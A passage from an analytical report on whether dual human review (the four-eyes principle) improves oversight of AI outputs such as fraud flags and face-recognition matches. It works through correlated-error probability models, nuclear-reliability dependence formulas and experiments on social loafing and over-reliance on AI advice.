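Green raised a more basic objection in a 2022 article on policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, draw on his work to explain why oversight can fail even when reviewers have training, time and authority. Organisations buy these systems for tasks that machines do better than people, such as finding patterns in huge amounts of data, and then expect people to check the results. Corrêa and colleagues still consider human oversight crucial to AI governance.

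A further objection, beyond poor performance, is that human sign-off on every output can make a defective system look acceptable, so its owner has less reason to repair or withdraw it. The EDPS shares this concern and, citing Green, recommends institutional checks such as public evaluation and approval before a system goes into use.

The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Some of its recommendations were unsafe or wrong for the patient. Its providers assumed that oncologists would notice, but many lacked the time to challenge the system or did not understand it well enough to do so. A second oncologist working under the same conditions would probably have had the same difficulty.

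Dual review could make the problem Green describes worse, because two signatures are more impressive than one. If Lang complained, the office could truthfully reply that two trained officials had confirmed the fraud flag, even if both had read only the score. Corrêa and colleagues think the AI Act risks placing too much of the burden on individual reviewers, whom they call "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain". They attribute this partly to the Act's lack of guidance on how deployers should organise oversight, which hiring more reviewers wouldn't change.

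This is a serious objection to using reviewers to excuse a bad system, but it doesn't rule out a second reviewer for a reasonably good one. The EDPS checklist treats a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm as unfit for use, and the EDPS thinks some systems, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, should be rejected outright. Two reviewers may even help to expose a bad system. If Amin keeps rejecting flags that Hughes has confirmed, and most of them involve holiday pay, the office has learned that its software misreads holiday pay. But somebody has to count those disagreements and have the power to switch the software off.

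The evidence supports expecting dual review in some sectors, but not as a general standard. It will probably spread first among EU institutions, whose own supervisor recommends it, and in banks and insurers, which are used to documenting their controls. Article 27 of the AI Act may encourage this, because it requires certain deployers to describe their human oversight arrangements in a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk system. A bank that has to write down who reviews its credit refusals may find it awkward to explain why one person is enough when it requires two for a large payment. Welfare offices and police forces make many of the decisions that can do the most harm when wrong, but they have less reason to adopt dual review because they handle more cases with tighter budgets.

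## How much can a second reviewer add in theory?

A second reviewer can stop anywhere from none to most of the wrong outputs that the first one accepts, depending mainly on how often the two make the same mistakes. The simple probability model below quantifies this effect, but its error rates are invented, so it can't predict how well a real office would do.

Suppose a face recognition system proposes 1,000 matches between people on camera and people on a watchlist, and 100 of the matches are wrong. A reviewer, Keller, checks them all. She accepts a wrong match with probability p = 0.2 and rejects a correct one with probability 0.05. On average, she accepts 20 of the wrong matches and rejects 45 of the 900 correct ones.

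Her colleague Osman, who is exactly as accurate as she is, then checks the same matches under the both-must-confirm rule. If their errors are independent, the chance that both accept a particular wrong match is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so only 4 get through. But both must also accept each right match. The chance of that is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the pair lose about 88 right matches instead of 45.

Osman therefore stops 16 wrong matches, but also about 43 right ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong match gets an innocent person arrested and stopping a right one lets a banned fan watch a game. It is much less obviously worthwhile if the watchlist contains people who are planning an attack.

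How many correct matches Osman stops for each wrong one also depends on the system's accuracy. If only 10 of the 1,000 matches were wrong, he would stop fewer than 2 of them, along with 47 correct ones. If 500 were wrong, he would stop 80 of them, along with 24 correct ones. A second reviewer with these error rates is therefore most useful behind a bad system, but an organisation probably shouldn't be using a system that is wrong half the time.

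### When both accept the same mistakes

Independence means that Osman is no more likely to accept a wrong match if Keller has accepted it than if she has rejected it. To drop this assumption, the model needs one more number, the correlation r between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two always go wrong on the same cases. The chance that both accept a wrong match is then

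P(both accept) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that both reviewers accept if their errors are independent, and the second is the extra chance from shared mistakes. (The formula follows because correlation is covariance divided by variance, where the covariance is P(both accept) − p² and the variance of one reviewer's verdict is p(1 − p).) With p = 0.2, the result is 0.04 + 0.16r. At r = 0.5, 12 wrong matches get through. At r = 1, 20 get through, as many as with Keller alone.

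The chance that Osman also accepts any one of the 20 wrong matches Keller accepted is p + r(1 − p). If his errors are independent of hers (r = 0), this chance is 0.2, and he catches 16 of the 20 on average. At r = 0.5, it is 0.6, and he catches only 8.

So an office can't judge a second reviewer by his general accuracy. It might test Osman on 100 wrong matches, see him catch 80, and expect him to catch 80 percent of Keller's mistakes, when he catches only 40 percent. It would have to measure how he does on the cases she got wrong.

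Correlation also reduces the number of right matches that Osman loses. If r is 0.5 for right matches too, the pair reject about 66 of them instead of 88. He still loses 2.7 right matches for every wrong one he stops, but he loses and stops fewer matches overall.

### Correlation without contact

Even if Keller and Osman worked in separate rooms and he could not see her verdicts, their errors would not be independent, because some cases are harder than others for everyone.

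Suppose 50 of the wrong matches are easy, and each reviewer accepts them with a probability of only 0.02. The other 50 are lookalikes, which each reviewer accepts with a probability of 0.38. The average is still 0.2, and Keller alone still lets 20 through, of which 19 are lookalikes. Osman has no contact with her, so their errors are independent within each group. Almost none of the easy matches get past both reviewers, but 0.38 × 0.38 = 14.4 percent of the lookalikes do. That is about 7 wrong matches, compared with 4 in the simple calculation. The correlation between the reviewers' errors across all 100 matches is about 0.2, although neither has influenced the other.

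The same thing happens whenever some cases are harder than others and both reviewers find the same ones hard. In the extreme case, every reviewer would miss the same 20 wrong matches and catch the other 80. Each reviewer would still catch 80 percent, but hiring more reviewers would not catch any of the remaining 20. Face recognition probably produces much of this unevenness, because the software looks for faces that resemble each other, so its wrong matches will often be people who look alike.

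Reviewers can also have different weaknesses. If Keller struggled with one half of the wrong matches and Osman with the other half, each would still let 20 through when working alone. But for any given match, one of them would accept it with probability 0.38 and the other with probability 0.02, so together they would let through fewer than one of the 100 on average, which is better than if their mistakes were independent. This supports De Cooman's idea of taking the second person from a separate team, provided that team makes different mistakes.

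### When sharing the work makes people less careful

The model so far assumes that Keller works just as carefully when she knows that Osman will check the same matches. Social loafing would raise p for one or both of them. If it raises p equally for both and their errors are independent, they do worse than one careful reviewer when p² exceeds 0.2, which means p is above about 0.45. At p = 0.5, for example, 25 wrong matches get through.

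That is a large decline, from missing one in five wrong matches to missing almost half. Milder loafing would reduce the benefit without cancelling it, since at p = 0.3 the pair still let only 9 through. But if the reviewers' errors are correlated, less loafing is enough to cancel the benefit. At r = 0.5, two reviewers do worse than one careful reviewer when p rises above about 0.31.

It also matters who becomes careless. Under the both-must-confirm rule, Osman can only remove matches from those Keller has accepted. If she stays as careful as before, at most 20 wrong matches get through, even if he accepts everything. The pair can do worse than that only if Keller relaxes because she expects him to catch her mistakes. If she accepted 40 percent of the wrong matches and he accepted 60 percent of those that reached him, 24 would get through.

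Cymek notes that working in a team may also make people try harder when others can see what each of them contributed and they want to outdo each other. If p fell to 0.15 for both reviewers, an independent pair would let only about 2 wrong matches through.

### Which rule protects the person?

Under the either-may-flag rule, a match counts as soon as one reviewer accepts it. Keller and Osman now stop one of the system's wrong matches only if they both reject it, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so 36 get through. But they also lose a right match only if they both reject it, which happens to about 2 of the 900.

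| Rule | Correlation r | Wrong matches accepted | Right matches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | – | 20 | 45 |
| Both-must-confirm | 0 | 4 | 88 |
| Both-must-confirm | 0.5 | 12 | 66 |
| Either-may-flag | 0 | 36 | 2 |
| Either-may-flag | 0.5 | 28 | 24 |
| Either of the two rules | 1 | 20 | 45 |

(The table uses the same r for both kinds of error, which need not be true in practice.)

Compared with Keller alone, each rule reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The more correlated the reviewers are, the less the choice of rule matters.

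Requiring both reviewers to confirm an output protects the person affected when the output is adverse, such as a watchlist match or Petra Lang's fraud flag, because either reviewer can veto it. The same rule works against the person when the output is favourable. Suppose the 1,000 outputs were recommendations to grant housing support, and 900 of them were right. If both reviewers had to confirm each one, the office would turn away 88 people who were entitled to support. If one acceptance were enough, it would turn away only 2, but it would also grant support to 36 people who were not entitled to it.

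A benefits office should decide against someone only if both reviewers agree. Requiring two people to confirm every output would also make it harder to cut people off wrongly, but it would make it harder for them to get support in the first place.

Some outputs benefit one person and disadvantage another. A high risk score in a domestic violence case can bring police protection for a woman and restrictions for her partner. Requiring both reviewers to confirm the score makes it less likely that he is restricted because of a mistaken score, but more likely that a correct score is rejected and she goes without protection. Letting either reviewer confirm the score alone has the opposite effect.

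An office could also send disagreements to a third reviewer. If Keller and Osman are independent, they disagree about roughly 118 of the 1,000 matches. With a third reviewer who is just as good and also independent, about 10 wrong matches get through and the office loses about 7 right ones, compared with 20 and 45 for Keller alone. Keller and Osman must each review all 1,000 matches, however, since otherwise nobody would notice a right match that Keller had rejected. The benefit also shrinks if most mistakes involve lookalikes, because these can fool the third reviewer too. With the mixture of easy cases and lookalikes above, about 16 wrong matches would get through instead of 10.

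### Dependence formulas from nuclear power

Engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents have the same problem when one worker checks another. Their standard formulas come from *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Swain and Guttmann consider a Person B who checks Person A's work and is about equally accurate. Squaring A's error rate would give the chance that A makes an error and B misses it only if the two were independent, which they call "most unusual". They also think it unusual, though less so, for B to miss every error A makes.

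They defined three levels of dependence for the cases in between. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) restates the formulas, and the table applies that version to Keller and Osman. Here p is the second person's error rate when working independently.

| Dependence | Chance that the second person errs if the first did | With p = 0.2 | Wrong matches accepted |
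|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.20 | 4 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.24 | 5 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.31 | 6 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.60 | 12 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 20 |

These equal p + r(1 − p), with r set to 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1. The lookalike example, where r was about 0.2, falls between moderate and high dependence.

Low dependence hardly changes Keller and Osman's joint error rate, but it matters a great deal when reviewers rarely make mistakes. If two reviewers each missed only 1 wrong match in 100, together they would miss 1 in 10,000 with independent errors, about 1 in 1,700 with low dependence, and about 1 in 200 with high dependence. Anyone who multiplies two small error rates should therefore have good evidence that the errors are independent. Swain and Guttmann likewise tell analysts to reconsider their assumptions when the joint error rate comes out very low.

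They offer no strict method for choosing a level of dependence, but they say it rises when two people have similar status, training and responsibilities, and when two tasks are close together in time and place. They advise an analyst who can't decide between two levels to use the higher one.

Their most helpful example is a man who checks his own tax return. If he adds up a column in the same order as before, dependence is high. If he adds it from the bottom up, dependence is low but not zero, because a badly written 3 may look like an 8 both times. If he waits a day and starts afresh, the two calculations are practically independent. But if he misunderstood an ambiguous instruction on the form, he will probably misunderstand it again the next day, and dependence is high or complete. A delay would also not help an official who wrongly believes that lump sums mean undeclared work.

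Swain and Guttmann chose the levels by judgment rather than measurement. An earlier scheme placed low, moderate and high dependence roughly a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way from independence to certain failure. They dropped it because even low dependence gave results too far from those for independence. They settled on about 5, 15 and 50 percent because these values gave believable answers, and described them as interim. According to Yang and Park, analysts have used the formulas unchanged for over four decades.

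Yang and Park have started to replace these values with estimates from data. They counted how often student operators of a simulated nuclear plant who failed at one action also failed at a later one. For eight pairs of actions, their estimates of dependence ranged from about 20 to 100 percent, all above the handbook's moderate level. However, each estimate is based on only one or two runs in which both actions failed, and the same student performed both actions. The study therefore gives little idea of how dependent two separate reviewers would be.

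*Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) covers a later method that borrows these formulas, and it puts more emphasis on why the first error happened. If an operator understood the situation but made a slip, a further error is no more likely than before. If he misunderstood it, further errors are likely until new information changes his mind. A long delay or a different crew may not be enough, because an organisation's culture can give both crews the same wrong idea.

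By this reasoning, Osman has a good chance of catching a match that Keller accepted by clicking the wrong button. If she accepted it because the two faces look alike, another look at the same pictures may not help much, but a second photograph or proof that the man was abroad might.

Whaley and Kelly also disagree with the handbook about the default assumption. For whole tasks, as opposed to single steps such as turning a switch, they would assume independence unless there is a convincing reason not to. That is probably too optimistic for two people comparing the same pair of photographs, since they share almost all their information.

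### When the reviewer starts from the system's ranking

A face recognition system may return a ranked list of candidates instead of a single match. In *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) study a general version of this task, in which an algorithm ranks items and shows the top few to a human, who picks one. They analyse mathematically when the two together are more likely to pick the best item than either would be alone. In their main model, the algorithm's and the human's rankings are both imperfect versions of the true order, and a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order.

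Suppose there are three candidates, and Novak is the right one. The algorithm ranks Adler first, Novak second and Weiss third. Keller would rank Weiss first, Novak second and Adler third. Either would choose the wrong candidate alone. But the algorithm shows Keller only its top two, Adler and Novak. This rules out Weiss, her mistaken first choice, and she corrects the algorithm's mistake by choosing Novak over Adler.

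The combination can also do harm when the algorithm ranks the right person first but Keller prefers the runner-up. Donahue and colleagues prove that if the two rankings are independent and equally accurate, and the algorithm shows exactly two items, the pair is more likely to be right than either alone.

The result reverses if the human is fully anchored, meaning that she treats the algorithm's ranking as the truth and her own ranking is an imperfect copy of it. The pair then do strictly worse than the algorithm alone, however accurate each of them is, for any shortlist of two or more options. She adds no information, so she deviates from the algorithm's first choice only by chance, and is more likely to abandon the right answer that way than to find it.

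This outcome is worse than in the earlier model, where full correlation meant that Osman copied Keller's verdicts exactly, so his review made no difference. If he instead trusted her completely but rejected 5 percent of the matches by accident, he would stop one of her 20 wrong matches and lose 43 right ones.

Full anchoring is an extreme assumption, so Donahue and colleagues also simulated partial anchoring with five items. The human and the algorithm together could still outperform either one alone if anchoring was fairly weak or the shortlist was short. Hiding the algorithm's ranking may not be enough to make the human independent, though, because the two can still make the same errors when they rely on similar information.

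Their model has one human, who must choose somebody from the list. This is a serious limitation for a face search, because the right person may not be in the database and a reviewer has to be able to reject every candidate. But they note that the model could also describe successive human decision-makers, with Keller drawing up the shortlist and Osman making the final choice. In a version with three items and a shortlist of two, the accuracy of whoever chose last mattered more than that of whoever drew up the list. An office that works this way would have some reason to put its better reviewer second. If both reviewers have to confirm a single match, and their errors are independent, the order makes no difference. When one accepts 10 percent of wrong matches and the other 30 percent, 3 percent of wrong matches get through whoever goes first.

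## Do two people check more thoroughly than one?

Two people together usually catch more than one person alone, even if each makes less effort than they would working alone. The main exceptions come from experiments in which pairs monitored an automated system at the same time. In those experiments, a second person added little or nothing unless each expected feedback on their own work.

### Watching an automated system together

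*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In simulated flights on a computer, they followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges. An automated aid prompted them when the map or gauges required a response, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right, so they could have caught every error.

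Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. If two people had each missed events at that rate independently, an average of only about 0.6 of the six events would have been missed by both.

The way the pairs divided the work may partly explain this. One student, the pilot, steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot was supposed to help watch the display, but also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. Skitka didn't record how often either student looked at the gauges, so the cause could be social loafing, distraction, or co-pilots who noticed something and kept quiet.

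Training students about both kinds of error helped more than adding a second person did. These students followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reached the same conclusions in the journal version of the experiment.

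Cymek cites a second aviation study, published by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues in 2001, as also finding no advantage for crews. It is probably weaker evidence, because Skitka writes that a companion experiment with pilots at NASA's Ames Research Center, apparently the same study, had no one-person crews for comparison. The study could show that crews of pilots make these errors too, but not whether a pilot working alone would make more.

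Later experiments measured how much each person checked. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey gave 36 participants three jobs to do at once in a simulated chemical plant: ordering chemicals, changing coolant and monitoring an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis, participants had to open two readings. Some were solely responsible for checking. Others believed that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses, and that only their joint performance would count. Partners couldn't see each other's screens or talk.

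On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while people with a partner each checked 85. Together, two partners covered 125, but chance could plausibly explain the difference between that and one person alone, so it was not statistically significant. If both partners had worked as hard as someone alone and had chosen cases independently, they would have covered about 137.

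The gain from 112 to 125 may still be real, because an experiment with 36 participants can easily miss an effect of that size. The trend over the 48 minutes is more worrying. Pairs had a clear lead at first, but it almost disappeared after about eight minutes, as people working alone began to check more and people with partners checked less.

The automated system in that experiment never made a mistake, so the researchers could count checks but not missed errors. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) included failures. In two experiments, people who had a partner and expected to be evaluated only as a pair found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. The combined performance of a pair was no better than that of one person working alone.

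A 25 percent drop in the share of failures each person finds doesn't normally cancel out the benefit of adding a second person. If someone working alone finds 60 percent of failures, two people who each find 45 percent should together find about 70 percent, provided their misses are unrelated. The gain would vanish only if one person alone found about 89 percent. Cymek's pairs therefore probably either missed many of the same failures or had little room to improve on one person, though a small gain could also have gone undetected.

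The result changed when people expected feedback on their own performance. They then checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Boehme and Schöbel, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had a similar result. People who had a partner but expected no individual feedback checked less than people working alone, and less than people who had a partner and expected individual feedback. In both studies the feedback was due only after the experiment, so expecting it must have been enough to make people check more.

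### Checking one after the other

In sequential review, the second person's effort seems to depend on how reliable the first person appears to be. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, had people check a document for errors. According to Cymek, those who followed a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, while those who followed a less reliable colleague did not.

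Cymek also describes an experiment in which people searched ultrasound images of a copper part for cracks and other flaws. Some of the second inspectors heard beforehand that their colleague was highly experienced, but this colleague had found only 66 percent of the flaws. These inspectors did just as well as those who had heard nothing about their colleague's experience. The mistakes they saw apparently influenced them more than their colleague's reputation.

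In 2022, Cymek and Manzey published two experiments that separated the effect of checking first or second from that of seeing the other person's verdict. Participants again did three jobs at once, including checking the quality of chemicals. In the experiment with blinded review, neither the first nor the second person loafed. In the other experiment, the second person saw the verdicts of a highly reliable partner, checked substantially less, and missed more defects as a result. Second checkers didn't use the time they saved to work harder on the job that was theirs alone. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both experiments.

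### Cymek's 2024 experiments

Cymek then tested whether the same would happen if people had only one job. Participants searched 320 images that resembled mammograms for the letter E, and had to ignore the letter F. Only 32 of the images contained an E. Each image was blurry except inside a small rectangle that participants moved with the mouse, so Cymek could measure how much of the image they had looked at. A coloured frame warned them if they took longer than about nine seconds on an image, but they could keep searching.

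The first experiment was blinded. Twenty people worked alone, 19 believed they were the first of two inspectors, and 21 believed they were the second. Those with a partner knew that only the joint result would count, the same arrangement that had led to loafing in the chemical plant. Their computers were not actually linked. Cymek formed the pairs afterwards by combining the marks of a first and a second inspector, and counted a target as found if either had marked it.

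None of the three groups loafed; they spent similar amounts of time and uncovered between 87 and 89 percent of each image on average. People working alone found 40 percent of the targets, and pairs found 71 percent. Pairs also raised more false alarms, but only 3.0 across all 320 images, compared with 1.6 for an individual.

The pairs found slightly more targets than the solo results would predict. Cymek calculates that two independent inspectors should find 64.93 percent of targets, but the formula printed beside that figure gives 63.7 percent. The pairs beat both figures because people who thought they had a partner individually found slightly more than solo inspectors did, 50 percent as first inspectors and 46 percent as second, although this difference was not significant. Two independent people with those rates would find about 73 percent. The pairs found just under that, so they missed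 the same targets only slightly more often than chance would produce. This is unsurprising, since they were strangers who exchanged no information and searched for randomly placed letters.

The second experiment had 19 people in each group. First inspectors knew that a colleague would see their marks. Second inspectors saw marks that they believed were their partner's, but Cymek had scripted them. The marks were perfect for the first 240 images and absent from the last 80, which contained nine targets.

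| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Targets found in the last 80 images | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |
| False alarms in all 320 images | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone, so the experiment does not establish that second inspectors loafed. First inspectors may instead have worked harder because a colleague would see their marks, though the extra time they spent compared with people working alone also fell just short of significance.

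The pairs' 67 percent is less certain than the 71 percent in the blinded experiment because Cymek combined the real marks of first inspectors with those of second inspectors who had seen only scripted marks. In a real pair, the second inspector would have seen the work of someone who found fewer than half the targets. Cymek notes that this might have made them search harder.

The scripted marks were also never false. Second inspectors had to find what a colleague had overlooked, much as Amin has to find the word "arrears" on Petra Lang's payslip after Hughes has missed it. Nobody in the experiment had to reject something a colleague had marked as right, as Osman does when he reviews a wrong face match that Keller has accepted.

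Participants reported little difference in effort between groups. In the second experiment, all three groups rated their effort the same on average, at 5.89 out of 7. Second inspectors were somewhat less likely than first inspectors to say they had worked as hard as they would have alone, but this difference was also just short of significance.

Even the time someone spends on a case can be a misleading sign of how thoroughly they checked it. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects on circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others saw marks supposedly made by a robot that had inspected the boards first. The robot marked about 95 percent of the defects but missed five near the end. Those who checked after it found 3.3 of those five on average, while students working alone found 4.2. Yet both groups uncovered almost the entire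 surface of the boards and took their time.

Cymek and colleagues suggest that students who followed the robot still searched but paid less attention to what they saw. Each case had only one human checker, so the experiment can't show what a second person would add. But Hughes is in much the same position as those students, because he reviews the result of a machine that is usually right. Even if he kept Lang's payslip open for a full minute, the office couldn't be sure that he had read it.

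### Why the results differ

The table compares the experiments that measured both individual effort and the joint result. The 2018 and 2022 studies have two rows each because their outcomes depended on the condition.

| Experiment | How the pair worked | Other jobs at the same time | Did people check less than someone alone? | Did pairs do better than one person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant, 2016 | At the same time | Yes | Yes | Not significantly |
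| Chemical plant, 2018, joint evaluation only | At the same time | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chemical plant, 2018, individual feedback expected | At the same time | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chemical quality, 2022, blinded | In sequence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chemical quality, 2022, verdicts visible | In sequence | Yes | Only the second person | Yes |
| Letter search, 2024, blinded | In sequence | No | No | Yes |
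| Letter search, 2024, marks visible | In sequence | No | Not significantly | Yes |

None of these experiments changed only the timing, so we can't conclude from them that sequential review works and parallel review doesn't. The people who worked at the same time were also checking an automated system, while those who worked in sequence were inspecting chemicals or images themselves. A reviewer who trusts both the system and a partner has two reasons to think that another check is unnecessary.

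Blinding helps explain the results for sequential review, because second checkers clearly reduced their checking only when they could see a reliable partner's verdicts. But it can't be the whole explanation, since partners in the 2016 chemical plant study still loafed even though they couldn't see each other's checks.

Cymek suspects that workload matters too. Second inspectors who could see their partner's results reduced their checking much more in 2022, when they had three jobs, than in 2024, when they had one. A heavy workload evidently doesn't cause loafing by itself, since people in the blinded 2022 experiment also had three jobs and did not loaf. But it may make people more willing to check less when they have an excuse, such as a partner who never seems to be wrong. The two studies also differed in other ways. In 2022, for example, a partner's alert indicated only that a chemical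 was defective, while in 2024 the marks showed exactly where to look.

The more reliable her partner Hughes is, the less reason Amin has to read the files carefully, so she may be least attentive on the rare occasions when he makes a mistake. Hiding his verdicts from her would only partly help if she knew his reputation or had worked with him for years.

How much a pair can add also depends on how well one person does alone. People searching for letters missed 60 percent of the targets, which left a partner plenty to find. In the 2016 chemical plant study, one person checked 78 percent of the diagnoses, leaving less for a partner to add. Cymek recommends double inspection mainly where individuals perform far below the desired level, where a miss is much worse than a false alarm, and where people have no competing tasks. A benefits office may well meet the first two conditions, but its caseworkers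 usually have competing tasks.

### What this means for reviewing AI output

The 2024 experiments are encouraging, but participants didn't start from AI output such as a score of 87 or a proposed match. The two aviation studies and the chemical plant experiments are closer to AI review in this respect, since people had to decide whether an automated system was right, and their results are less favourable. None of the experiments above had two people review an automated system's output one after the other, as Hughes and Amin do.

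The samples were also small. Cymek chose the group sizes in 2024 to detect large differences, so the blinded experiment suggests severe loafing is unlikely but can't rule out a modest amount. Participants worked with strangers for about an hour, and Cymek thinks loafing could be greater in a real workplace, where people feel less observed. In the blinded experiment, all groups sped up, from 8.8 seconds per image in the first quarter to 6.9 in the last. Someone who reviews fraud flags all year has far more time to develop such habits.

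Letter searches also have an answer that anyone can recognise on sight, whereas a caseworker may read a payslip carefully and still misunderstand it.

Pairs in the letter search also spent about twice as much time on each image as people working alone. Some of their advantage may come from the extra time, and Cymek did not test whether one person with twice as long would have found as many targets. These results therefore don't show whether an office that has 20 minutes of staff time per file should give it all to one reviewer or divide it between two.

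### The bribery experiment the EDPS cites

In Schikora's bribery game, corrupt deals succeeded more often with two officials than with one, so the game does not support the four-eyes principle, although the EDPS cites it in favour. Cymek's 2024 experiments would have been better evidence that a second person helps to catch mistakes.

The EDPS also expects a second person to strengthen accountability. In the 2018 chemical plant experiments, however, people who shared a task checked less carefully unless they expected feedback on their own work. A second reviewer may therefore weaken accountability if the office records only the joint result.

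## Do two people resist wrong AI advice better than one?

Two people do not necessarily resist wrong AI advice better than one. In one experiment, groups that had to agree on an answer accepted wrong advice more often than individuals did. In another, people who saw a second opinion as well as the AI's advice accepted wrong advice less often, but they also rejected correct advice more often. No experiment seems to have tested two people who each hold a veto, so the evidence applies only indirectly to officials like Hughes and Amin.

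### Over-reliance and under-reliance

**Over-reliance** means accepting an AI system's advice when it is wrong, and **under-reliance** means rejecting it when it is right. Researchers usually report these as the share of wrong advice that people accept and the share of right advice that they reject.

A study has to report both, because a reviewer can easily reduce one by increasing the other. If Hughes rejected every fraud flag, a study that measured only over-reliance would give him a perfect score, even though the office would never act on a real case of fraud.

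As with Keller and Osman's face matches, whether such an exchange improves overall accuracy depends on how often the system is right.

Over-reliance also differs slightly from automation bias. If Hughes reads Petra Lang's payslip carefully but misunderstands it, he counts as over-relying on the software even if its score didn't influence him.

### Groups that had to agree

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 326 online workers in the United States to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw eight facts about each defendant, such as age, race and earlier crimes, along with a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial tool that several US states have used. Ninety-three participants worked alone, and the others formed 49 groups of three and 43 groups of two. Group members discussed each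 case in a chatroom and could move on only when they had all chosen the same answer.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions accepted (over-reliance) | 53% | 68% |
| Right predictions rejected (under-reliance) | 37% | 24% |
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The difference in accuracy was not significant, but the other two differences were. Groups followed the AI more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, so their losses on wrong predictions cancelled most of their gains on right ones.

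The way groups used the AI's prediction may explain this. In the chat logs, many groups began by discussing the prediction, and some members cited it to support their own view. Others used it to end a disagreement. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

However, groups did sometimes correctly overrule the AI's wrong predictions, and when they did, they were more confident in their decision than individuals who did the same. Chiang and colleagues suspect that a group rejects the AI's advice when one member strongly disagrees with it, and accepts it when everyone is unsure. If so, discussion would help when a payslip is clearly marked "arrears" but might do harm when the payslip is ambiguous.

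If two people each accepted 53 percent of wrong predictions and either could veto a prediction, the pair would accept at most 53 percent, even if they always made the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, they would accept 28 percent, but they would also reject about 60 percent of the right predictions. The groups could accept 68 percent of wrong predictions because a member who doubted a prediction had to persuade the others or give in, while a reviewer with a veto can reject it alone.

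The groups were fairer by one measure. Individuals correctly judged 48 percent of Black defendants and 62 percent of white defendants, while groups correctly judged 57 and 59 percent. The gap narrowed mainly because groups did better on Black defendants, but also because they did slightly worse on white defendants. Four other fairness measures showed no significant difference between groups and individuals, so this result is weak support for using a second reviewer to guard against discrimination.

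Participants also divided the credit or blame for each decision between themselves, the AI and any teammates. Group members took less credit for correct decisions than individuals did and gave more to the AI, after adjusting for the number of parties sharing it. For wrong decisions, groups and individuals did not differ significantly in how much they blamed themselves or the AI, so the presence of a second person seems neither to have shifted blame to the software nor to have made people feel more responsible.

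The task was hard for laypeople. In a pilot study without AI advice, participants were right only 47.5 percent of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin. The AI was right about 57 percent of the time on the same cases, so people had some reason to follow it. Group members were also anonymous strangers who worked together once. Officials who know the rules and have documents to check might defer less to the AI.

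### Discussion before or after the advice

Natali, Marconi and colleagues found a more favourable result for groups in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*. They gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated chatbot, which answered 13 puzzles correctly and 6 wrongly. Twenty-two students worked alone and the rest worked in teams of four. Everyone first wrote down their own answer. Some teams then discussed the puzzle for a minute before seeing the chatbot's answer and for another minute afterwards. Other teams saw the chatbot's answer straight away and had two minutes to discuss it.

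Teams that saw the advice first solved 79 percent of the puzzles, and teams that talked first solved 75 percent. Individuals with the chatbot solved 69 percent, about the same as the chatbot alone. Wrong advice misled team members less often than it misled individuals. Teams that talked first were misled less often than teams that saw the advice first, but they also stuck to their own wrong answers more often when the chatbot was right.

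The comparison between the two kinds of team is too small to settle whether it is better to see the advice first or later. The paper mentions six teams, although its statistics imply seven. The difference in accuracy is only two or three puzzles. Teams that saw the advice first also had twice as long to discuss it.

In Natali and colleagues' study, discussion reduced the number of errors from 38 to 32 in the teams that talked first. The chatbot's advice, with another minute of discussion, then reduced it to about 19. These figures don't clearly support the researchers' conclusion that discussion with peers is the most powerful aid to performance.

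The type of task may explain why these teams resisted wrong advice and the groups predicting crime did not. A student who solves a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, but nobody can prove that a defendant will reoffend. Lang's payslip is closer to the puzzle, because Amin could point to the word "arrears". Officials checking a risk score would have much less to point to, and discussion might only lead them to agree on the software's answer.

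### When one person gets a second opinion

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) studied people who decided alone but could see both the AI's advice and a second opinion. In three experiments, online workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. The AI was right about 15 of them.

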